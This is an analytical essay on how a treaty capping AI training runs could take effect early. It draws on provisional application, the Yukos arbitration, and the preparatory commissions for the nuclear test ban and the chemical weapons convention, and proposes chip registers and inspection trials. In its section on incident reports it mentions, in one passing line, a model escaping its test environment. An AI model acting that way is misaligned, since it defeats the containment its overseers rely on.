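Unless the states agree otherwise, a state that breaks a provisionally applied treaty is responsible under international law, as it would be if the treaty were in force, and it can't use its domestic law as an excuse. A country whose president exceeded his powers by agreeing to provisional application could disown the agreement only if the violation of domestic law was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

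A state can apply a treaty provisionally without ratifying it, and can keep doing so after the treaty has entered into force for others. Negotiators could also make a treaty enter into force earlier by requiring fewer ratifications, but it would still bind only the states that had ratified it.

The weakness of provisional application is that a state can easily end it. The state can give notice that it will not join the treaty, or rely on other grounds that the Guide recognises. For example, it might stop applying the treaty while still planning to ratify it, or suspend it only toward a state that has seriously breached it and resume once that state has remedied the breach.

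The Commission considered adding a minimum notice period, like the twelve months in Article 56, and decided against it. A government could therefore leave and exceed a training cap on the same day, as it could after ending its Article 18 duty. It would still be responsible for any breach before leaving. The parties to an AI agreement could easily require longer notice, and probably should.

Provisional application can last for decades when states find it useful. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules, provisionally from 1948 until the mid-1990s. But trade rules give every member ongoing benefits that it would lose by leaving, and a training cap might not.

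### What arms control treaties applied early

Arms control negotiators have used provisional application several times, usually for much less than the whole treaty.

| Agreement | What states applied | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty, 1990 protocol | Listed provisions, mainly on information and consultation | 19 Nov 1990 | 12 months, extendable |
| CFE Treaty, 1992 agreement | The whole treaty | 17 July 1992 | Entry into force, 9 Nov 1992 |
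| CFE Document of 1996 | Parts of a revision of the limits on forces at Europe's edges | 31 May 1996 | 15 Dec 1996, as first agreed |
| Open Skies Treaty | Rules on notifications, personnel and a consultative commission | 24 Mar 1992 | 12 months, extendable |
| New START | Listed provisions, mostly preparatory | 8 Apr 2010 | Entry into force, 5 Feb 2011 |
| Ottawa Convention | Core bans on landmines, for states that opted in | Each state's declaration | Entry into force for that state |
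| Arms Trade Treaty | Rules on when to refuse arms transfers, for states that opted in | Each state's declaration | Entry into force for that state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (Syria) | The whole convention | 14 Sept 2013 | Entry into force for Syria, 14 Oct 2013 |

The CFE Treaty is the most encouraging case. In July 1992, when some former Soviet republics had still not ratified it, its parties met in Helsinki and agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally for up to 120 days. They used the time to exchange data and send inspectors to check each other's starting figures. The treaty entered into force after 115 days.

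No party had to meet the treaty's limits on tanks and artillery during those 115 days, because they all had 40 months to make their reductions. But they counted the 40 months from July rather than November, so provisional application brought the final deadline forward by almost four months. An AI treaty could also count its deadlines for registering chips or closing unlawful clusters from the start of provisional application.

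It also helped that ratification was nearly complete. The US Senate had given its consent in November 1991, so in the United States provisional application came after legislative approval. The case shows that states can use this method to avoid waiting for a few late ratifications. It is much weaker evidence that they would apply a whole treaty from the day of signature.

The negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty were more cautious. Article XVIII listed the provisions that signatories would apply from the start. These kept the treaty's machinery working but did not include its main right, to fly over one another's territory. Countries carried out trial flights during the almost ten years before the treaty entered into force, but under separate arrangements.

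Part Eight of New START's Protocol had a similar list. The United States and Russia left out the limits on warheads and launchers, which they had seven years after entry into force to meet anyway. They also left out on-site inspections, and because the previous treaty's inspections had stopped in December 2009, American and Russian inspectors went more than a year without visiting each other's bases.

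Article 18 of the Ottawa Convention on landmines lets a state declare that it will apply the first paragraph of Article 1 provisionally. That paragraph bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but the duty to destroy existing stocks does not apply until later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar clause covering all of its Article 1, according to the treaty texts that the International Law Commission collected.

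Under both conventions, a state can make the declaration only when it ratifies or otherwise gives its final consent. The clause therefore helps a state that has finished its domestic procedures and is waiting for other states, but not one that is still waiting for its own legislature.

The Arms Trade Treaty goes further, because Article 23 lets a state declare at signature that it will provisionally apply Articles 6 and 7, which forbid some arms transfers and require it to assess the risks of others. A government could begin applying these rules before its parliament had voted. This is the more useful model for AI, since much of the delay may come from domestic approval. However, exporters that objected to the rules could choose not to opt in.

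The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. When Syria joined in September 2013, it announced that it would apply the convention immediately rather than wait the usual 30 days. The head of the body that runs the convention replied that he would forward Syria's "request" to the other parties, and none objected.

This is the Commission's example of a declaration by one state, but it doesn't quite fit the Commission's own rule, which requires the other parties to accept the declaration expressly rather than by silence. If a state wanted to join an AI agreement in this way, the other parties should reply in writing that they accept.

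Work to destroy Syria's chemical weapons equipment began on 6 October, eight days before the convention entered into force for the country. That is the fastest practical result of any case in the table, but Syria was under exceptional pressure. The United States had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and on 27 September the UN Security Council ordered Syria to cooperate with the destruction of its weapons. It is therefore hard to credit provisional application with much of the result. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again, including at Douma in 2018.

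None of these cases required rival powers to meet a numerical limit between signature and entry into force. A training cap that applied from signature would require more of them than the CFE Treaty or New START did.

### The Energy Charter Treaty and the Yukos case

Governments often agree to apply a treaty early only "to the extent" that their own law allows. Courts have spent about twenty years working out what this phrase means in the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy.

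Under Article 45(1), signatories apply the treaty provisionally "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent with" their constitution, laws or regulations. A Russian deputy prime minister signed the treaty on 17 December 1994. The government sent it to the State Duma in 1996 and stated in an accompanying note that its provisions were consistent with Russian law, but the Duma never ratified it.

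In 2003 and 2004 the Russian authorities took the most valuable assets of Yukos, then the country's largest private oil company. Its main shareholders, companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, began arbitration against Russia in The Hague in 2005. They relied on Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors take a government to arbitration. Russia replied that it had never ratified the treaty and that Russian law did not allow arbitrators to decide disputes over taxation and other public powers. Article 45 required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally only as far as their own laws allowed, so if Russia was right about its law, it did not have to apply Article 26.

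Three tribunals each interpreted the clause differently. The District Court of The Hague (2016) describes the arbitrators' reasoning, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) describes the Court of Appeal's. The last column shows how each interpretation would apply to a training cap with the same clause, in a country that allows provisional application but has no law restricting AI companies.

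| Decision | Question under the clause | Result for Russia | Result for a training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, 2009 | Does domestic law allow provisional application at all? | The whole treaty applied | The cap applies |
| District Court of The Hague, 2016 | Does domestic law have a basis for this particular provision? | No duty to arbitrate | The cap does not apply until the legislature acts |
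| Court of Appeal of The Hague, 2020 | Does domestic law rule out applying this type of provision provisionally? | Duty to arbitrate | The cap applies unless such a rule exists |

The arbitrators worried that, on Russia's reading, a state could make "fluctuating, uncertain and un-notified assertions" about its own law after a dispute had begun. They also noted that Austria, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Romania and Turkey had used the clause to avoid applying any of the treaty. None had used it to exclude only individual provisions. In July 2014 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay just over $50 billion.

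The District Court annulled the award in 2016, and the Court of Appeal restored it in 2020. The appeal judges thought the lower court's approach would make provisional application much less useful in practice, since states often make treaties to do things their law does not yet provide for. They added that Russia would have lost even on its own reading, because its foreign investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly allowed international arbitration.

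The words "to the extent" give Russia's position some support because they suggest that a state might apply only part of the treaty. The Court of Appeal's reading allows for this, while under the arbitrators' reading a state must apply either the whole treaty or none of it. The court's reading also doesn't excuse a state simply because it has no relevant law. It is probably the best of the three readings, but a government that signed in 1994 could hardly have been sure that judges would choose it.

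The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's complaints about how the lower court had interpreted the treaty, according to the court's summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021). It sent only one issue to another court, an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. Russia lost there too, and the Supreme Court dismissed its final appeal in October 2025. AP (2025) quotes the court as calling this "a definitive end" to the Dutch case.

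**Enforcement abroad.** The Yukos shareholders still have to find Russian assets that courts will let them take. English judges rejected the argument about non-ratification in November 2023, according to Kommersant. In March 2026 the High Court in London allowed the shareholders to pursue Russian state assets in Britain. By then interest had raised the claim above $65 billion, but they had recovered only about $1.9 million (roughly 0.003%), mostly by selling vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026).

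Russia is appealing. In October 2026 the English Court of Appeal ordered it to provide nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it might not pay if it lost, according to *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* (Simson, 2026).

U.S. courts have not yet settled the question of Russian law. A federal judge had treated the arbitrators' view of it as binding. In August 2025 an appeals court set that decision aside and told the judge to decide independently whether applying the arbitration clause provisionally was consistent with Russian law (Rao and Wilkins 2025, *Hulley Enterprises Ltd., et al. v. Russian Federation*). The appeals court left open whether the judge must follow the Dutch rulings.

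The American case is now on hold (Dreid (2026), *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*). The month before, the court had suggested waiting for the appeals court to decide another case with the same underlying issue (Simson (2026), *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*). An American court has still not settled which parts of the treaty Russia had to apply, 32 years after Russia signed it.

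Yukos is strong evidence that provisional application can create serious legal obligations, but it does little to show that a powerful government will comply with them. Russia took the assets and has so far paid almost nothing. Companies could bring the case only because the treaty gave investors a right to arbitration, which an AI agreement between governments would probably not include.

The Energy Charter Treaty had better withdrawal terms than the default rules. Russia gave notice on 20 August 2009, and provisional application ended 60 days later, on 19 October. The arbitrators found that the treaty would protect investments already made in Russia for another twenty years. An AI agreement could likewise require 60 days' notice and protect inspection records long after a state leaves.

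Its clause on domestic law is a worse model. A better clause would require each government to list, at signature, any provisions it could not yet apply. A government that listed nothing could not later cite its domestic law as a reason for not applying the treaty. The other side would know about any exceptions before it began limiting its own training runs, and could refuse to sign if there were too many.

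### The constitutional objection

The main objection to provisional application is that it lets a government bind the country before the legislature has agreed. During the Yukos litigation, an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court noted that critics saw it as a threat to the separation of powers, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Setting the Stage for the Final Yukos Setting Aside Verdict* (2021). He also gave the argument in its favour, that states get a treaty's benefits without waiting for lengthy ratification procedures.

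In Australia, governments since 1996 have normally put treaties before parliament for 15 or 20 sitting days before taking binding action. If a treaty applied from signature, that review would come too late. Some countries have a stricter rule. Colombia joined the Vienna Convention with a reservation to Article 25, explaining that its constitution did not recognise provisional application. According to the Russian government's note to the Duma, 12 of the 49 signatories of the Energy Charter Treaty declared that they could not accept provisional application.

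Russian law allows provisional application but requires the government to submit the treaty to the Duma within six months. The arbitrators in the Yukos case treated this as an internal rule, so missing the deadline did not end Russia's duties toward other states. That makes sense internationally, since foreign governments can't be expected to monitor the Duma's timetable. But it means a deadline meant to protect the legislature may not do so unless it is in the treaty itself.

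In the United States, the objection concerns the Senate. The Constitution does not mention provisional application. Presidents have treated it as a kind of executive agreement, which they can make only if they already have the authority to carry it out. On that view, a president could agree to exchange data about government computers, but could not make it a crime to train a large model.

Even limited provisional application can last long enough to make the Senate's consent seem unnecessary. The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary treaty in December 1977 and began applying it the next month. The Senate never consented, and the two governments renewed the arrangement for decades. Few people object to an agreed maritime boundary, but senators would have good reason to object if a president kept applying a major limit on AI in the same way.

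The 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining shows how a time limit on provisional application can protect a legislature's power to decide on a treaty. The United States applied the agreement provisionally and took part in the international body that oversees seabed mining. This arrangement had an end date, and it lapsed in November 1998 because the Senate, which kept its power to decide, had not approved the underlying treaty. The treaty's supporters lost the benefits of provisional participation as a result.

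**Applying only part of the treaty** provisionally, as states did with Open Skies and New START, avoids much of the objection. But the cap itself is the part most likely to need a legislature's approval, so this approach may leave the most dangerous activity unrestricted.

An opt-in clause accommodates countries such as Colombia without holding up everyone else. In an agreement between rivals, the clause also needs a reciprocity condition. Washington would not want to start obeying a cap while Beijing was still deciding whether to opt in. The treaty could therefore provide that no opt-in takes effect until both governments have opted in.

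Negotiators could also limit early application to duties that the executive branch can already carry out alone. A president who orders officials to send information abroad is using existing powers, so a legislature has less reason to object. How much restraint this would produce depends on which duties the executive can carry out without the legislature.

### Which AI duties could start at signature

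The table sorts the likely duties in an AI agreement by whether an American president could carry them out without a new law. It is a rough guide, since no government has tried this and some of the answers would be challenged in court.

| Duty | Could the executive start at once? | What might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other side of government training runs | Yes | Secrecy rules |
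| Declare large government computing sites | Yes | Secrecy rules |
| Declare large private computing sites | Partly | Officials may lack the information or the right to share it |
| Keep records of government training runs | Yes | Little |
| Allow visits to government facilities | Mostly | Classified work, and funding for many visits |
| Cap the government's own training runs | Perhaps | The 1961 statute on arms limits |
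| Allow inspections of private data centres | Only if the owners agree | Companies' constitutional protection against searches |
| Cap companies' training runs, with penalties | No | Needs an act of Congress |

**Notifications** are the easiest place to start. The president could order agencies to tell China before they began any training run above a stated size. The duty would be modest. The two governments would have to agree on how to count operations and whom to contact, but they would need to do that anyway.

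Declarations are harder because companies own many of the largest sites. Officials could declare the ones they knew about from building permits, power connections and satellite images. They might ask companies to report the rest, and a president could try to use the Defense Production Act to make them do so, as Biden did. If a company refused and challenged the order, the declaration might be incomplete for months. An honest government would therefore list the sites it had confirmed separately from those it had only estimated.

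Visits to government facilities could begin quickly at civilian supercomputers. Weapons laboratories would need more preparation, because federal law restricts what officials may reveal about nuclear weapons design. A sensible first step would be a few visits to sites both sides had chosen in advance, to test whether inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips without seeing what the computers were running.

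Private data centres are different, since the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that let officials obtain a warrant if a chemical company refused an inspection. An AI agreement would need a similar law. Until it passed, inspectors could visit only companies that consented, and companies with something to hide would be the least likely to consent.

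A cap on the government's own training runs would be a real limit and would not require a law regulating companies. The president directs the agencies involved and could order them to stay below the cap. But if it covered military training runs, the 1961 arms control statute might require Congress to vote on it. A cap limited to civilian agencies would avoid this problem but would leave out the runs that China probably cares about most.

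Chinese ministries can regulate AI companies without a vote in the legislature, as they did with their 2023 rules on generative AI. China could therefore probably restrict its companies before the United States could. But it would have little reason to do so alone, and American negotiators could not offer an equal restriction in return until Congress acted.

The two governments could deal with this by applying the agreement in two stages. Notifications, declarations and a few agreed visits would start at signature. The cap on companies would start on the first day of the month after both governments had notified each other that their domestic rules were in place, even if the treaty had not yet entered into force. The European Union and South Korea used a clause of this kind in their 2010 trade agreement, which applied provisionally once both had completed the necessary procedures.

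Under such a clause, Congress could pass the law on AI companies while the Senate was still debating the treaty. The cap could then start without the Senate's two-thirds vote, which would save time but might persuade some senators to oppose both the law and the treaty. If Congress did not pass the law, companies could keep training models above the cap, though each government would at least have a list of the places where the other country was most likely to be training them.

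## Preparatory commissions that monitor before entry into force

If two governments exchanged lists of computing sites when they signed a treaty, someone would still have to maintain the lists, compare them with other evidence and prepare inspectors. A preparatory commission does this work. Signatories set it up to build a treaty's institutions while they wait for ratifications. Its members have duties to the commission, such as paying for it, but they don't have to follow the treaty's limits until the treaty enters into force.

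Most preparatory commissions only prepare for a treaty's entry into force. The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has also run a worldwide monitoring network for more than two decades, although the treaty is still not in force. This network is the best precedent for checking what states do between signature and entry into force. It would be hard to copy for AI, because its instruments work from thousands of kilometres away and most checks on computer chips can't be done from that distance.

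### How the signatories set up the CTBT commission

The signatories created the Commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, by adopting a resolution at a meeting in New York. The resolution did not need ratification. A state becomes a member by signing the treaty, so the United States and China belong on the same terms as states that have ratified. The main rules are in the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996):

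- **Legal standing.** The Commission is an international organisation and can make agreements with governments.
- **Money.** All signatories pay each year, in shares adapted from the United Nations' own scale. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of the bill normally loses its vote until it does.
- **Decisions.** Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, the chair puts off the vote for 24 hours to keep trying. After that, a decision of substance takes two-thirds of the members present and voting.
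- **Staff.** A provisional technical secretariat does the daily work and may employ only citizens of signatory states.
- **Monitoring.** The Commission builds and tests the network, and its mandate includes "provisional operation as necessary".
- **Lifespan.** The Commission exists until the end of the treaty's first conference of parties, then hands everything over to a permanent organisation, the CTBTO. (People usually call the Commission itself the CTBTO.)

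The treaty requires the monitoring system to be operational on the day the treaty enters into force, which gave the signatories a good reason to start early. An AI treaty could include the same requirement.

Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reports that the Commission's members suspended its first session on 22 November 1996 because they couldn't agree on the budget, structure or personnel. The secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, a little under six months after the treaty opened for signature.

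This is close to provisional application, since the Commission runs systems that the treaty describes. But the resolution does not put the ban on testing into effect, so a signatory that carried out a nuclear test would not violate the resolution, though it might violate its duty under Article 18.

### The monitoring network

The network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete. The Commission had certified 307 of them as meeting its technical standards by the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

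| Facility | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | The same, as a supplement | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound too low for people to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases | 73 | 80 |
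| Radionuclide laboratory | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 14 | 16 |

Stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna over satellite, mobile and internet links, most in near real time. Software there picks out signals that seem to come from the same event and estimates where and when it happened. Analysts review the results and list the events in a bulletin. The Centre gives signatories the raw data and its analysis, about 36 gigabytes a day in 2025, and each government draws its own conclusions.

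The monitoring system took a long time to build. The first facilities received certification in 2000, and the total reached 300 in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. It describes the remaining facilities as the hardest, both logistically and politically, and the Commission added only seven in the next six years. Even the first certifications came about three years after the secretariat opened, longer than the median ratification lag of 22 months.

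### The six North Korean tests

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests. The network detected all of them.

| Date | Stations that detected it | Seismic magnitude | Outside estimates of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 22 | 4.1 | Under 1 kiloton |
| 25 May 2009 | 61 | 4.5 | 2–5 kilotons |
| 12 February 2013 | 96 | 4.9 | 6–16 kilotons |
| 6 January 2016 | About 100 | 4.9 | 7–10 kilotons |
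| 9 September 2016 | More than 100 | 5.1 | 10–25 kilotons |
| 3 September 2017 | More than 130 | 6.1 | 140–250 kilotons |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Commission publishes magnitudes, and governments and independent seismologists estimate the yields. One formula, based on Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan, is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For the 2017 test, a magnitude of 6.1 gives a yield of about 160 kilotons. But an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of 1.85, and a deeper explosion or softer rock produces weaker waves. For the smaller tests the formula gives lower yields than most analysts do, partly because they allow for how deep the North Korean tunnels are.

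Seismologists can also tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. But seismic waves can't show that an explosion was nuclear. To show that, the network needs to detect radioactive gas, and it has clearly linked gas to only two of the six tests. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and a station at Takasaki in Japan did so 55 days after the 2013 test.

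The data also arrived quickly. In 2013 signatories had the first results little more than an hour after North Korea's test, before North Korea announced it. The EU told a 2025 conference on the treaty that independent data had reached decision-makers in time for a swift international response.

This is a strong record, but the tests were fairly easy to detect. North Korea announced them and carried them all out at one known site. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. It often detects smaller ones, but these six cases are little evidence of how well it would detect a much smaller test that a government tried to hide.

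### What has to wait for entry into force

The most important power the Commission lacks is on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, any party may request an inspection, and inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometres if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve. Until then, no Executive Council exists to approve a request, and states have no duty to admit inspectors.

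The Commission can only prepare for inspections. It writes the manual, buys and tests equipment, and trains people. In 2025 Namibia agreed to host a full-scale practice inspection in 2026, the first since 2014.

The Commission also has no power to find that a state has broken the treaty. Its data centre reports events, and governments judge them. After entry into force, the secretariat still could not rule on violations, but the parties would have a formal way to demand explanations, and the treaty's Executive Council or conference of parties could take a case to the United Nations. The UN Security Council did not need a ruling from the Commission to impose sanctions on North Korea five days after the 2006 test.

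The lack of inspections matters most in disputes about very small explosions. In March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that Russia and China were "testing at yield", which he called an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both countries deny it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that very small tests at the old test sites might go undetected without on-site inspections, and that one state might accuse another of cheating. Inspectors might settle such a dispute, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it enters into force.

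Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, suggested a partial remedy in 2023. The United States, Russia and China would use radiation detectors to monitor each other's "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. This would need only political agreement, but it would cover only the experiments that governments chose to show.

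### Money and the holdouts

The Commission's 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, or about $139 million at the one-to-one exchange rate it uses for planning. The total is the same as in 2025, with no allowance for inflation.

By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 94% a year earlier, and 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. If the contributions due equalled the budget, roughly $13 million and €9.5 million were missing. In May 2026 the EU (2026) noted a slight improvement but asked the secretariat to share contingency plans in case the money didn't arrive. It also worried that the frozen budget would harm station upkeep. In a later statement, the EU called payment a legal obligation. The only penalty the Commission states for not paying is the loss of a vote, which seems mild for a government that has lost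 interest.

The United States' assessed share is about 22%, so it can't have withheld all of it for 2025. But American support has been conditional for years. A defence law for 2018 restricts funding for the Commission, with an exception for the monitoring network. In June 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed repealing the restriction (Foster (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

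Entry into force would not necessarily solve the money problem. The permanent organisation for chemical weapons, whose treaty has been in force since 1997, was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its contributions. It may have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

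The American position on testing is also unsettled. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests President Trump announced in late 2025 would not include underground nuclear tests, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. DiNanno told senators the following March that officials were still assessing whether to resume testing. In September the Arms Control Association said the administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive testing that year, but the White House was probably still exploring its options.

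The three large holdouts still take part in the network. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. In 2025 the Commission trained Russian station operators near Moscow and worked on renewing a seismic station at Norilsk. China gained a certified infrasound station the same year. The United States supplied software for the data centre.

### The chemical weapons commission

The Chemical Weapons Convention also had a preparatory commission, which worked in The Hague from February 1993 until the convention entered into force in April 1997. It drafted inspection procedures, designed the forms states would use to declare their chemicals, tested equipment and trained inspectors. But it did not monitor states, and they did not have to declare their stocks or open their factories to it.

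The reason is mostly practical. A factory that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes ingredients for nerve gas, so an inspector has to know where the factories are and go inside. States did not have to declare their sites or admit inspectors until the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. The CTBT's signatories could start monitoring one another before entry into force, using instruments on their own territory or that of willing hosts.

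The drafters allowed time for preparation by delaying the convention's entry into force until at least two years after it opened for signature and 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary provided that ratification on 31 October 1996, which gave the commission six months' notice of the starting date. Inspections began in June 1997, little more than a month after entry into force.

The commission's preparation was worthwhile. If the new organisation had started writing manuals and hiring inspectors only in April 1997, the convention's limits might have gone unchecked for another year or more. But the commission did nothing to restrain or observe states in the four years before April 1997.

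### Does early monitoring remove the pressure to ratify?

One argument against a working interim body is that states can benefit from it indefinitely without ratifying the treaty. The United States and China have not ratified the CTBT, but they receive data from its monitoring network, vote on the preparatory commission's budget and have citizens working in its secretariat. Russia kept these benefits after it withdrew its ratification. If signatories already have most of what they wanted from a treaty, they have less reason to spend political effort on ratifying it.

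The order of events doesn't fit this explanation very well. The US Senate refused its consent in October 1999, before the Commission had certified a single station. Opponents argued that nobody could verify the treaty, and a working network has since made that argument harder to sustain. The other holdouts also had reasons unconnected with the Commission. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that Iran objected to the treaty as too weak on disarmament. The Center also thought North Korea would want a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea before joining. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, so they are not members of the Commission, and being outside it has not persuaded them to join.

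Other states kept ratifying after the network began to work. According to the Arms Control Association's list, six of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires ratified it after 2000, the last being Indonesia in 2012. The list has more than 65 ratifications by the end of 2000, counting Russia's, which was later withdrawn. Under the chemical convention's rule, the CTBT would therefore have entered into force by the middle of 2001. The requirement that particular states ratify is enough to explain the delay.

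The Commission may still reduce the pressure to ratify. It clearly makes it easier for a signatory to stay outside the treaty, and we cannot observe what would have happened over the past thirty years without it. But without the Commission, governments would probably have had neither a treaty in force nor a shared monitoring system when North Korea tested in 2006, and that seems worse than having the system alone.

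The danger that early monitoring weakens the pressure to ratify could be smaller for AI. The CTBT network reassured the main nuclear powers, which had already stopped testing. An AI commission would watch companies train ever larger models, so governments that feared those models would still want the cap. But a minister could cite the commission as evidence that the problem was under control. To make this harder, the commission could publish a yearly comparison of the largest known training runs with the cap awaiting ratification.

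### Watching chips from a distance

Training an AI model produces no signal like the shock waves from an underground nuclear test, which the testing state can't block. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of how many chips it could run. But the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, and they use a lot of electricity either way.

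Inspectors can't work out the total number of operations from an electricity bill. If a site has enough power for 50,000 chips, they still have to find out what the chips were doing and for how long. A developer might also split one training run across several sites, each of which would look harmless on its own.

Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips at first, so they can tell whether the chips are training models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later allow some of this checking with fewer visits, but the coalition would first have to develop them.

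A cap on AI training is therefore closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By default, an AI preparatory commission would write forms and train inspectors for a few years while companies continued training models. To do more, it would need governments and companies to give it access before the treaty required them to.

Chip sales records are a partial exception. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their sales records could show roughly how many chips entered a country even if its government declared nothing. This would be the closest AI equivalent to a foreign seismometer, but the evidence becomes less reliable after the first sale because owners can resell or smuggle chips. The main producers would also have to cooperate. Many of the best chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily join a body of states that included China,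 so the commission might have to get the records from the companies that design and order the chips.

### Tasks for an AI preparatory commission

The United States, China and other signatories could create a commission on the day they sign a treaty, using a resolution like the 1996 one. The table compares what the commission might do with what the technical body and member states would do after entry into force under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The middle column is a suggestion and is not from their draft.

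| Subject | Preparatory commission, from signature | Under the draft, after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Collect sales records and voluntary declarations in one register | Members locate existing chips and track new ones |
| Computing sites | Record declared sites and check them against power and satellite data | Large groups of chips stay in monitored facilities, with challenge inspections to find others |
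| Use of chips | Try out inspection tools at sites that volunteer | Inspectors have continuing physical access |
| Training runs | Agree on how to count operations | Large runs need approval, and the largest are illegal |
| The cap | Measure how quickly better methods are weakening it | The technical body may change it, subject to a veto |

**The chip register** should probably come first, because it uses records that already exist. The commission could compare the number of chips makers shipped to a country with the number its government declared. Inspectors could begin with any large differences, though these would not prove cheating, since chips break and companies resell them.

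Declarations of computing sites are more sensitive than seismic data, which can be shared widely without much harm. The CTBT network's readings also help with tsunami warnings. A list of a country's most important data centres would help spies and military planners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information, and a government might reasonably hesitate to take that risk before its rival had accepted any limit.

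One way around this is to give the commission a digital fingerprint of the declaration rather than the declaration itself. At signature, each government would list all its sites and chips, add a long random number, and run the file through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code. Nobody could work out the list from the code. When the treaty entered into force, the government would hand over the original file, and the commission would run the same function again. Changing even one site would produce a different code, so each state's baseline would be fixed at signature. A government could still leave a site off the original list, so inspectors would still need the chip register.

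**Trials of verification tools** could start at a few data centres belonging to governments or willing companies. The commission could ask a company to run a mixture of training and ordinary use for a month without telling the inspectors which was which. The inspectors would try to tell them apart and estimate the total number of training operations. If they were wrong by a factor of five, negotiators would want to know before anyone relied on the cap. Trials would also show how much access inspectors need, which companies and security agencies are bound to argue about.

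These trials would serve roughly the same purpose for AI as the practice inspection in Namibia is meant to serve for the test ban. They would not catch a hidden training run, because only owners who volunteered would take part.

**Incident reports** need the least access. Governments could tell the commission when a model escaped its test environment, helped with a serious attack or behaved in a way its developer couldn't explain. The commission could write a common reporting form and send every signatory a summary with trade secrets removed. Reporting would be incomplete, because companies don't like to publicise their failures and governments don't always hear about them, but it would still give officials from rival countries practical work to do together while their legislatures considered the treaty.

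None of these tasks would give the commission the power to approve a training run, lower the cap or declare a state in breach. Signatories that wanted it to have those powers before the treaty entered into force would have to apply the relevant articles provisionally.

### Founding rules for an AI commission

The CTBT commission's voting rule would probably not suit the United States or China. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can overrule either country. That is tolerable for decisions about seismic stations, but neither government is likely to let other countries decide which of its data centres inspectors may enter. A sensible compromise would require a state's consent for any visit to its territory but let a two-thirds majority decide budgets, hiring and technical standards. If those decisions also required consensus, either country could stop the commission by refusing to approve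 its staff.

The rule on unpaid contributions is also too slow. If ratification takes about two years, a government could withhold its contributions for half of that time before losing its vote. Signatories could instead pay for the first two years when they sign.

A preparatory commission for an AI treaty need not cost much. Scher and colleagues put the price of one Nvidia H100 chip at about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, the CTBT commission's yearly budget would buy about 4,500 chips, less than a twentieth of a 100,000-chip cluster. Unlike the CTBT commission, an AI commission would have no undersea cables or Arctic stations to maintain, but it would have to pay engineers enough to keep them from joining the companies they were inspecting.

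Speed would be harder to achieve. The CTBT commission needed about three years to certify its first facilities, and an AI treaty might enter into force or fail sooner than that. If the AI commission waited for tamper-resistant chips before it began monitoring, it could easily have no monitoring results by then. Sales records, declarations and visits to volunteers would produce less reliable evidence, but inspectors could start collecting it within months.

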